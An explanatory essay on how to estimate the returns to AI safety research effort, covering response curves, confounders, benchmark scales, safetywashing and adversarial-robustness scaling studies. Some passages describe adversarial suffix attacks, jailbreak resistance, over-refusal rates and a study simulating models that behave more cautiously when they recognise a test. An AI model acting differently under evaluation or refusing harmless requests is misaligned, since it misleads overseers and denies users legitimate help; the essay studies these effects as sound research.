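# Research designs for estimating how safety progress responds to added effort

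## What it means for safety progress to respond to effort

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. They work on alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model), and testing models before and after release. Companies, governments and charities fund this work through salaries, grants and compute (chips, data centres and electricity). They decide how much to fund without good evidence of what more work would achieve. Economists face the same problem when they study the returns to science in general, and most methods for dealing with it come from economics and medicine.

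Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies move compute out of capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful. In their illustration, a company raises the share of its compute that goes to other research and development, including safety, from 4 per cent to 11 per cent. A laboratory head might ask how much safer the company's models would be as a result. A foundation making grants faces the same question in dollars. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites two larger figures: OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend a fifth of the compute it had then secured on aligning superintelligent systems, and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

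None of these figures is based on a measured return. Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard." The paper considers a regulator that promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay each advance in AI by no more than a year. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a company that put all its compute into safety would need at least 17.2 months to learn enough, and it has 30. If the true productivity is below 57 per cent of the assumed value, no rule can keep both promises, so the policy could be impossible even if Gan's assumption is too high by less than a factor of two.

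The effect of added effort is the progress made on a problem over some period with that effort, minus the progress made on the same problem over the same period without it. Effort, or the dose, is the input being studied, whether money, researcher hours, hours of work by AI agents, or compute. Only one of the two scenarios ever happens, so an investigator always has to infer the progress in the other.

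### Curve, elasticity and tractability

The response curve is the relation between the amount of effort and the safety progress it causes. A plot of past spending against past progress is not necessarily a response curve, because the spending may not have caused the progress.

Elasticity is the percentage change in progress caused by a one per cent change in effort. If elasticity is one half, quadrupling effort doubles progress, and halving effort reduces progress to about 71 per cent of its original level.

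Tractability is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls this solvability and defines it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would be expected to solve. Its scoring table runs from 100 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, in which the charity adopted the definition, puts problems where progress is easy at 10 to 100 per cent per doubling and those where it is slow at about 1 per cent.

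Elasticity and tractability can differ greatly, because elasticity measures new progress relative to the progress already made, while tractability measures it relative to the size of the problem. If a field has solved 4 per cent of its problem and has an elasticity of one half, 10 per cent more effort raises its progress by about 5 per cent, but this increases the share of the problem solved only from 4 per cent to about 4.2 per cent.

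A funder also needs to know the marginal return, which is what the next unit of effort adds, but the average return is easier to estimate from past records. If 100 researchers would fix 40 of a model's flaws in a year and 200 would fix 50, the larger team averages one fix for every four researchers, but the second hundred add only one for every ten. A funder who used the larger team's average to predict what the second hundred would add would expect 25 fixes instead of 10.

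The returns also depend on how long the funder waits. In the short run, there may be few trained people and no organisation able to spend new money. For example, one commenter who looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors could identify nobody to fund. Over a longer run, funders can pay to train people and build tools. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk that an hour spent early on recruiting others could well yield a hundred hours of labour later. A study that stops after a year would miss nearly all of these later gains.

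Adding people is different from adding calendar time. In some research, each stage must be finished before the next begins, as with the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra people working in parallel help less and less. Ord cites *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later, but is less sure of this factor than of any other in the essay. Gan's model illustrates how large the difference between the two inputs could be. In the model, half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling the time available doubles what the laboratory learns, while doubling the safety share adds only 21 per cent. Even a twentyfold increase, from 5 per cent of compute to all of it, multiplies learning by only 2.74. These assumptions were chosen for illustration,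 but two sound studies could find very different returns if one varied headcount and the other varied deadlines.

### Four shapes

Suppose a field has spent $100 million and solved a fifth of its problem. Several curves pass through that point, and they imply different amounts of progress from further spending. In the table, P is the percentage of the problem solved and E is total effort.

| Shape | Formula | Gain from $100 million to $200 million | Gain from $200 million to $400 million |
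|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | P = a × ln(E/E₀), with E₀ = $25 million | 10 points | 10 points |
| Power law | P = a × √E | 8 points | 12 points |
| Saturating | P = 25 × (1 − e^(−E/c)) | 4 points | 1 point |
| Threshold | P = 0 below difficulty D, 100 from D onward | nothing, or the whole problem | nothing, or the whole problem |

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of progress, so each further point costs more than the last. Elasticity falls as spending rises, from 0.72 at $100 million to 0.48 at $200 million. On a power law, elasticity is constant, here one half, and each doubling multiplies progress by 1.41. Neither curve can continue indefinitely on a finite problem. A saturating curve has a ceiling, here 25 per cent, as one would expect if a method works against only some of the failures that matter.

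The threshold curve fits the example only if the fifth of the problem already "solved" has no value by itself. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the 80,000 Hours framework, discusses causes like this, where work does little or no good until someone combines it all at the end. A funder can learn almost nothing from partial progress on such a problem about what the next doubling would achieve.

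### Problems of unknown difficulty

The logarithmic curve is the usual default. The main argument for it, in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, starts with a one-off problem that is completely solved once total effort reaches some threshold D, and not at all before. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test of this uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt suggests that, for any amount X, one should put no more than a 30 per cent chance on D lying between X and 10X.

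Someone that uncertain should spread their belief smoothly and widely over a logarithmic scale, on which $10 million to $100 million takes up as much room as $100 million to $1 billion. Cotton-Barratt approximates this belief as flat between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y, which makes D "log-uniform". The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then the fraction of the scale already covered:

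log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Each doubling of effort covers the same length on a logarithmic scale, so each has the same initial chance of success. Failure after effort z rules out every difficulty below z, so the remaining probabilities must be rescaled to add up to one. The chance that the next doubling succeeds then becomes log 2 / log(y/z).

If a problem has a difficulty between $10 million and $10 billion, and funders have spent $100 million on it without success, two of the range's three factors of ten remain. Doubling the spending covers 0.301 of a factor of ten (the base-ten logarithm of 2), so the next $100 million has a 0.301/2, or about 15 per cent, chance of solving the problem. If they had spent $1 billion without success, the next doubling would have a 30 per cent chance but would cost ten times as much. The first extra million would then add about a fifth as much to the chance of success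 as it does at $100 million.

The 15 per cent chance per doubling depends heavily on the assumed range. Raising the upper end from $10 billion to $1 trillion lowers it to 7.5 per cent. Allowing an even chance at the outset that the problem has no solution lowers it to 6 per cent. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper end. Under that distribution, the chance per doubling stays constant as failures continue, instead of rising slowly.

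The actual curve for a single problem is a step, and only the funder's expectation, averaged over the places where the step might be, is logarithmic. For a whole field of dissimilar problems, Cotton-Barratt makes the stronger claim that actual returns should also look roughly logarithmic. If there are about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, then each tenfold increase in spending solves another batch of problems with a similar total value. The approximation gets worse near the beginning and end of a field, and it fails where one discovery is far more valuable than the others. In a spreadsheet model with 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before and all worked on at once, marginal returns fell by a factor of only 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, compared with 2 under the logarithmic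 rule.

Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, supposes that an ordinary problem has a 10 per cent chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times more tractable would certainly be solved by the next doubling, and such problems are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10 per cent chance, and Kwa doubts that many solvable problems are that hard. Most should therefore lie within a hundredfold range of tractability.

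Kwa lists exceptions, including problems that nobody has a plan for attacking and problems that may be impossible. A commenter on the essay calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting belief for people who know nothing about a problem's structure, and gives COVID vaccines as a case where people did understand the structure. Increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced a vaccine and distributed it to billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could. The argument for logarithmic returns is therefore a reasonable starting point for a funder with no data, but it isn't evidence of how any actual safety problem responds to effort.

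### Why the record misleads

Comparing what people spent on safety in the past with what they achieved doesn't reliably show how much the effort helped. Confounders affect both effort and progress, so the correlation between the two misstates the effect of effort.

Researchers join a line of work when early results are good, and funders follow them, so the funding gets credit for progress that would have happened anyway. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* analyzes a related effect among charitable causes. The more that other funders share one's values, the less one can infer from a cause's existing funding about what the next dollar would do there, and in the extreme case one can infer nothing. The bias can also run the other way if a company assigns more people to a problem because it is proving unexpectedly hard, which makes effort look useless or even harmful.

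Growth in general AI capability also affects safety progress. Better models help safety researchers write code and run experiments, so progress can speed up with no change in the safety budget. Better models can also be harder to control, which makes the safety problem larger. The amount of compute spent on safety can change even when its share is fixed. In Gan's scenario, where a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, a constant 5 per cent share for safety provides twice as much compute after six months. Progress from outside a field complicates estimates elsewhere too. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing research, where most progress probably comes from biomedical work directed at other things.

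The measures of progress also change or stop working. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge for language models, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. It interprets this as diminishing returns, but MMLU scores cannot exceed 100, so gains must shrink as models approach the top, whatever the true returns are. When researchers replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one, scores drop and cannot be compared with earlier ones. Finding a measure that has a fair chance of showing the effect of doubled effort is a separate problem.

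### Four ways to estimate the response

In a randomised experiment, the investigator chooses how much effort to add and randomly assigns which teams receive it. If teams are picked at random to get double the compute, promising problems are as likely to fall in one group as in the other, and both groups work with the same generation of models and face the same test. This deals with the confounders better than any other design can, but it limits experiments to small increases over short periods, since few laboratories would randomise a tenth of their budget for five years.

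Experiments are easiest where effort can be counted and results arrive quickly. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its flaws before others do, and its effort is measured in the hours that people or AI agents spend attacking. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it fails less often. Effort here is the compute spent or the number of such inputs. The results are commonly measured by robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker alters each one within a fixed bound. A model that correctly labels 95 of 100 photographs, but only 60 after small changes to their pixels, has a robust accuracy of 60 per cent.

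In a natural experiment, a rule, a deadline or chance, rather than the investigator, assigns effort for reasons unrelated to expected progress. For example, a funder without enough money for several equally good proposals might choose among them by lottery. The added effort can be much larger than an experimenter could fund. But researchers have to argue that the assignment was unrelated to expected progress, and the argument differs from case to case.

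An observational estimate uses data on the effort people chose to put in and adjusts statistically for other factors the analyst can measure, such as the capability of the models in use. Most fitted estimates of research productivity are of this kind. They can cover decades and whole industries, but they cannot adjust for confounders that nobody recorded, and researchers seldom record their sense that a problem is close to being solved.

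Forecasts are for problems where none of the other designs is possible, perhaps because there is only one such problem and work on it has not begun. Forecasters state in advance how much progress they expect with and without the added effort, and someone scores the forecasts when the outcome is known. Fixing the prediction and the measure beforehand stops anyone from choosing a more favorable test later. But if a foundation funds the added effort, no one can score the forecast of progress without it, because that outcome never happens.

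## Measuring safety progress and the effort behind it

Each of these designs compares effort with progress, so the investigator must measure both. Neither has a natural unit, and the choice of unit can change the result.

### What to count as progress

The most common outcome measure is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test items on which a model behaves as it should. Benchmarks are easy to run and repeat, but most count failures without weighting them by severity. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, and that only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. About four in five tested only for risks that their designers had already identified.

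A pass rate also leaves out how often a situation comes up in real use. On one benchmark, Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests involving self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful requests, so it failed about twice as often on the hateful ones. When Yu and colleagues multiplied these failure rates by how often users make each kind of request, the ratio rose to about six.

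Some scoring rules reward a model that makes no judgement. In the R-Judge benchmark, models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a model answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested.

Headroom closed is the fraction of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score that a method removes. Raising a score from 60 to 70 closes a quarter of the headroom, as does raising it from 90 to 92.5. The measure makes gains from different starting points easier to compare, but only if a perfect score is possible. If 4 per cent of the answer key is wrong, the real ceiling is 96, so the first gain closes 28 per cent of the available gap and the second closes 42 per cent.

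An audit score comes from examiners, human or AI, who did not train the model and who choose their own questions. Audits can find problems that no benchmark designer thought of, but their results depend on the examiners' skill and time, so two audits a year apart may differ because the second team was better. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, simulated this by instructing models to be as cautious as possible under evaluation. When the instruction affected only some questions, a statistical check for improbable answer patterns caught at least 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models. Catching a model that was cautious on every question required an earlier measurement of the same model.

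The cost of defeating a safeguard has no upper limit, so it remains informative after benchmark scores reach their maximum. But it covers only harms that involve an attacker, and it falls when attack tools get cheaper, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Rising and falling returns from the same results

Suppose a team adds effort in three equal steps, and a model's accuracy on a safety test rises from 50 per cent to 96.4 per cent. The log-odds in the table are the natural logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures.

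| Units of effort | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Error rate | Proportional cut in errors | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 50% | | 0 | |
| 1 | 75% | 25 points | 25% | 50% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 90% | 15 points | 10% | 60% | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 6.4 points | 3.6% | 64% | 3.30 | 1.10 |

Returns fall if the team measures accuracy, rise if it measures the proportional cut in errors, and stay constant if it measures log-odds. Headroom closed equals the proportional cut in errors when the ceiling is 100 per cent, so a study using it would also report rising returns. The pattern also depends on the starting point. If three steps of the same size in log-odds had taken the model from 3.6 per cent to 50 per cent, each step would have added more accuracy than the one before.

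The right scale depends on how much harm failures do. If each failure does the same harm, accuracy is appropriate, and the first step counts for more than the third because it prevents 250 failures in every thousand attempts rather than 64. But if an AI agent has to take a hundred actions in a row without a failure, each with the error rate in the table, the third step raises its chance of success from about 1 in 38,000 to 1 in 38.

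*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about training compute. In its analysis, benchmark accuracy flattens as it nears 100 per cent, while the number of "nines" of reliability (99 per cent, 99.9 per cent and so on) keeps rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The paper also notes that more capable models may do more harm each time they misbehave. If a model's misbehaviour rate fell from 4 to 3 per cent while the average harm per incident doubled, its safety score would improve but expected harm would rise by half. Investigators should therefore choose the scale before they see the results, and publish the raw counts so that others can convert them.

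Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing that works in log-odds. For each test item, the model's log-odds of passing are

a × (θ − b)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Because the method estimates the difficulty of each item, it can put models that answered different questions on one scale. This helps when a harder test replaces an easier one, provided the two have some items or models in common.

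It does not produce a single safety score, though. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted eight safety benchmarks, using up to 192 models, one factor explained only 47 per cent of the differences between models, and three explained 77 per cent. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A team judged only on refusals could therefore appear to make great progress by making its model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

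### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can rise because people worked on safety or because the model became more capable overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety scores are correlated with general capability. They found the weighted combination of scores on 12 general capability tests that varied most between models. This combination explained about 71 per cent of the variation in those scores across 26 chat models, and they used it as each model's capability score. They calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, which is 100 per cent when the models fall in the same order on both.

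About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 82 per cent for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, and 81 per cent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5 per cent with one another. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) was negatively correlated with capability, at −28 to −43 per cent, and more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability improvements as safety improvements "safetywashing".

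The correlation with accuracy depended on the measure as well as the subject. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a standard measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1 per cent.

Later studies of how models behave have found a weaker link between general capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10. Wang and colleagues found that scores on two knowledge tests correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when they increased the number of models from 21 to 40. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation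 of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18. Correlations from a few dozen models, including those in *Safetywashing*, are therefore rough guides, and investigators should recalculate them for the models they study.

Researchers can remove the capability component by estimating, across many models, the safety score that usually goes with a given capability score, and counting only the difference from that score. For example, if a new model gains 5 points in capability and 8 in safety, and a 5-point capability gain usually comes with 4 points of safety, the adjusted safety gain is 4 points.

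Another way is to subtract each model's and each language's average. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compares ten models in ten languages. The correlation between attack success and a model's general knowledge was −0.47 before subtracting these averages and −0.03 after. The simplest solution is to apply different safety methods to the same starting model, but Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often stop doing this once a benchmark becomes popular.

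Adjustment can also discard real progress. In the example above, the safety work might have caused the gain in capability, perhaps by teaching the model to check its reasoning. All 8 points would then be an effect of the added effort, and the adjustment would remove half of them. A funder who wants to know what the effort achieved should count all 8, while one who wants to know whether safety is improving faster than capability has more reason to adjust. In a randomised experiment where both groups start from the same model, the investigator can compare raw safety scores and report any change in capability separately.

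The capability score may be a poor measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) examines an earlier attempt to reduce many tests to a few underlying abilities. That attempt scored 0.70 on a fit index, below the usual minimum of 0.90, and its largest factor was closely related to model size. The two tests Wang and colleagues used measure knowledge but not planning or tool use, so their adjusted scores may still reflect those two abilities.

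### Scores that shrink under better testing

Even a well-chosen measure can overstate progress if the test is too weak. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of image classifiers that resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, alongside the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained with a valid attack.

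| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Original model, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first version | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, on a stronger model | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | |

MeanSparse is an addition to an already trained model that blocks small variations in its internal signals. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) reported in *MeanSparse* that it raised the record from 71.07 to 72.08 per cent. A later attack designed to get past the blocking reduced the figure to 68.94 per cent, about 2 points below the previous record. The other MeanSparse entry and the Neural ODE entry also ended up below the models they modified.

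The size of the correction varies by model. Many conventionally trained models on the leaderboard lose a few hundredths of a point or nothing, while the large losses are mostly among models with unusual components that can interfere with standard attacks. An investigator therefore can't subtract a fixed allowance from every score. A study that compares funded with unfunded teams needs equally determined attackers for both, and it should test old and new models with the same current attacks. The problem extends beyond images. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that several of the most cited benchmarks for AI agents needed substantial correction after independent checks.

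### Counting effort

Dollars are the natural unit for a funder because they combine salaries, compute and everything else. But a pay rise adds dollars without adding work, and cheaper chips provide more compute for the same money. Headcount ignores compute and gives an intern the same weight as a senior scientist. AI agents make it even less useful, since a researcher who directs twenty of them still counts as one person. Hours are more precise, if people record them. Compute is easy to count in principle, but better algorithms let researchers do more with the same amount. Fogelson and colleagues therefore use "effective compute", which multiplies raw compute by the improvement in hardware and algorithms.

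Estimates of the field's size are rough. A 2022 count of staff at each organisation put the number of technical AI safety researchers at 277, with a range from 99 to 558, and found another 86 people in non-technical work. Much of the uncertainty was about whom to include. For example, the count included 25 people from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group. The center's website listed 40 people, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns, but one reader thought only about six did alignment research.

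The same exercise estimated that the number of technical researchers had grown by 28 per cent a year since 2000, assuming that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero at its founding to its size in 2022. An estimate of the returns to effort based on that series would therefore depend mostly on when organisations were founded.

Spending is harder to estimate because AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its secured compute to safety in 2023, but the pledge doesn't show what it actually spent. Assuming each technical researcher costs $300,000 a year, the 2022 headcount range implies annual spending of $30 million to $167 million, excluding compute.

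Some work counts as both safety and capability research. Ren and colleagues describe how researchers may present capability work as safety work to attract grants, and how people label almost anything from a safety team as safety research. Suppose a company has 50 people working only on safety and 100 whose work serves both purposes. A year later, it has 60 and 200. Its safety effort has grown by 20 per cent on the narrow definition and by 73 per cent on the broad one. If safety progress rose by 30 per cent that year, the implied elasticity is about 1.4 on the narrow definition and 0.5 on the broad one, so analysts should report both estimates.

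### Why paper counts became unreliable

Papers are easy to count, and researchers have used them as a measure of both effort and results. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains why paper counts no longer work as a measure at arXiv, the main public archive of AI papers. Before AI tools, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, but only two more to reach 40,363. Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions in the archive's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years. The technology reporter 闻乐 (2026) adds that arXiv has complained of thin papers and of single studies split into several.

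If the number of safety papers doubles because AI makes writing easier, an analyst who treats papers as results will conclude that productivity doubled, while one who treats them as effort will conclude that twice the work produced no extra safety. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected ones, so later counts also reflect the limit. The 2022 headcount exercise has a different problem, because its formula multiplied output by the number of researchers and so could only show that doubling the researchers would double the number of posts.

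### How errors in effort bias the estimate

Random errors in the record of effort make its effect look smaller than it is. Suppose an analyst compares many teams, plotting the logarithm of progress against the logarithm of effort, so that the slope is the elasticity. If the errors have nothing to do with true effort or with anything else that affects progress, then in a large sample

estimated elasticity = true elasticity × V / (V + U)

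where V is the variance of true effort between teams and U is the variance of the errors, both on the logarithmic scale. Some teams that seem to have worked unusually hard were only recorded that way, and their ordinary results flatten the line. If the true elasticity is 0.6 and V and U are both 0.09, the estimate is 0.3. Adding more teams makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centred on 0.3. Random errors in measured progress are less damaging, since they widen the margin of error without flattening the slope.

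Adjusting for capability can make this bias worse. If the most capable companies also do the most safety work, the adjustment removes much of the true variation in effort and leaves the errors in place. If it removes two thirds of V in this example, the estimate falls to 0.15.

Systematic errors can bias the estimate in either direction. If every company overstates its safety spending by half, the elasticity is unaffected, but the return per dollar looks a third too low. If companies relabel more of their capability work as safety each year, the error grows with capability, and its effect on the estimate is hard to predict.

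A second record of effort can correct for random errors if its errors are independent of those in the first. For example, an analyst might have both payroll data and researchers' own reports of their hours. If the two are equally noisy, the correlation between them estimates V / (V + U). In the original example that correlation would be 0.5, and dividing the estimate of 0.3 by it recovers the true elasticity of 0.6. Experimenters need this correction less because they set each team's budget themselves, but they still have to check how much of it the team used.

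## Experiments that vary the training budget

Experimenters can set a model's training budget far more exactly than a team's effort. The usual design is a dose-response study. Researchers keep the training method fixed and train many models, varying the compute, the data or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They then give every model the same safety test and fit a curve to the results. Because they set the budget themselves, they avoid most of the confounders in the historical record.

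### Fitting the curve

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the training budget of classifiers for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that RobustBench uses. An attacker may change each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In their version of adversarial training, software alters each training image in ten small steps before the model learns from it. Each such training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

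They trained eight sizes of one type of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million artificial images. The whole project took 238 training runs and more than 10²² arithmetic operations. They then fitted a formula for the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the error from too small a model, the second is the error from too few images, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. A program tries many starting guesses for the five constants and keeps the set that brings the predicted losses closest to the observed ones. The best fit was A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Two more constants allow for the quality of the artificial images. The formula also did well at predicting the losses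 of models trained on two sets of images left out of the fit as a check.

Training compute is proportional to N × D, and the fit implies that a developer should increase the two at about the same rate. The reducible part of the loss, L − E, is then proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.117. Doubling compute removes about 8 per cent of the reducible loss, and a tenfold increase removes about 24 per cent.

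The fit also showed that the previous record holder was too large for its budget. With the same compute, a model less than a third of its size reached a robust accuracy of 71.59 per cent, compared with the record holder's 70.69. A larger run reached 73.71 per cent, which still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026.

### A ceiling near 90 per cent

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert loss (L) into robust accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. Setting L equal to E gives a ceiling of about 90 per cent. The table applies their published constants to a hypothetical supply of perfect artificial images.

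| Training compute (operations) | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10²² | 81% |
| 10²³ | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 89% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

They estimate that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

Part of the missing 10 per cent comes from faults in the test. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong. Based on this review, the team classed 727 as invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Assuming people would recognise every image the model got right, their average score is 90.46 per cent, close to the fitted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49 per cent and the human score to 96.46 per cent. Three team members are a small sample, but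 the result suggests that some of the apparent shortfall in robustness is not a safety problem.

The height of the ceiling is much less certain than the fit within the data. The largest run in the main fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so a prediction for 10²⁵ extrapolates by a factor of 40,000, and one for 10³⁰ by a factor of about four billion. The data constrain E only through a slight bend, where losses fall more slowly than they would without a floor. A small change in how the formula models that bend can move the ceiling by several points.

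Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas, which give different results when extrapolated. For images from one of their best generators, the three predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 at 10²⁵ operations. On the straight line above, these correspond to accuracies of 88, 80 and 79 per cent. The formula that gives 88 per cent has no floor on loss, so it implies no limit on accuracy below 100 per cent. The other two put the limit at 90 and 87 per cent with perfect images, but at only 84 or 85 per cent with images from that generator. All three formulas imply that the earlier record holder was too large, a conclusion that needs much less extrapolation.

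Curves fitted without a floor can predict impossible values. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared existing image models and found that the success rate of attacks fell by 13.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The fitted line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and gives negative success rates beyond that. The comparison is also observational, since the models came from different developers who used different data and methods.

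### Attackers gain more from each doubling

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first posted in 2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues varied the attacker's compute as well as the defender's. Most of their models classified text, for example as spam or not spam. In the main attack, a program adds ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of a text and keeps changing them until the model gives a wrong answer. The main model family, Pythia, has ten models ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data.

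Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On the spam task, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Adversarial training improved robustness at every size, and on several tasks five rounds cut attack success from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute than smaller ones to become equally robust.

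The researchers then calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate after each amount of adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 at every model size, so attackers gain more from a doubling of compute than defenders do. If the slope were one half, a defender who doubled the training compute would increase the compute an attacker needs by only 41 per cent. Adam Gleave, one of the authors, had described the relation as proportional in an earlier talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), so the final result is worse for defenders. He also said in the talk that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. However, a defender needs to spend that compute only once per model, while an attacker has to spend more on every text.

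Howe and colleagues also found that the whole relation between attack and defence compute shifted in the defender's favour as models got larger. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it, but this is another extrapolation.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the Pythia results under a plan registered before looking at any outcome. The compute needed to push attack success on the spam task below 10 per cent grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95 per cent interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training, while its original training takes ten times as much compute. Adversarial training fell from about 0.3 per cent of original training compute for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest.

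### Small doses of safety data

Many newer studies vary the number of safety examples used to fine-tune a language model, that is, to train it further after its main training. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) did this for a text model, and *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) did it for models that also process images. Both tracked over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests.

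| Model type | Safety examples | Safety result | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 600 | 2.75% unsafe | 11.4% |
| Text | 1,000 | 1.00% unsafe | 13.0% |
| Text | 1,800 | 0.70% unsafe | 12.2% |
| Images and text | 1,000 | score of 87.90 | 4.06 |
| Images and text | 20,000 | score of 95.85 | 8.86 |
| Images and text | full set | score of 96.89 | 6.26 |

Most of the gain comes early in both. *SafeMol* (2026) found a similar plateau at about 2,000 examples in a chemistry model. But whether returns have run out depends on the scale used to measure them. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment* treats the text model as essentially converged by 1,000 examples, yet the next 800 removed 30 per cent of the remaining unsafe answers.

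An average can also hide large differences between harms. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), raising the number of safe examples from 80 to 200 increased the safety score on drugs and weapons from 56 to 73, and another 200 did not raise it further. On national security, the score fell from 81 to 78. The kind of example also matters. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 instructions written as lists or poems, and 50 safety examples in the matching style were enough to preserve its safety.

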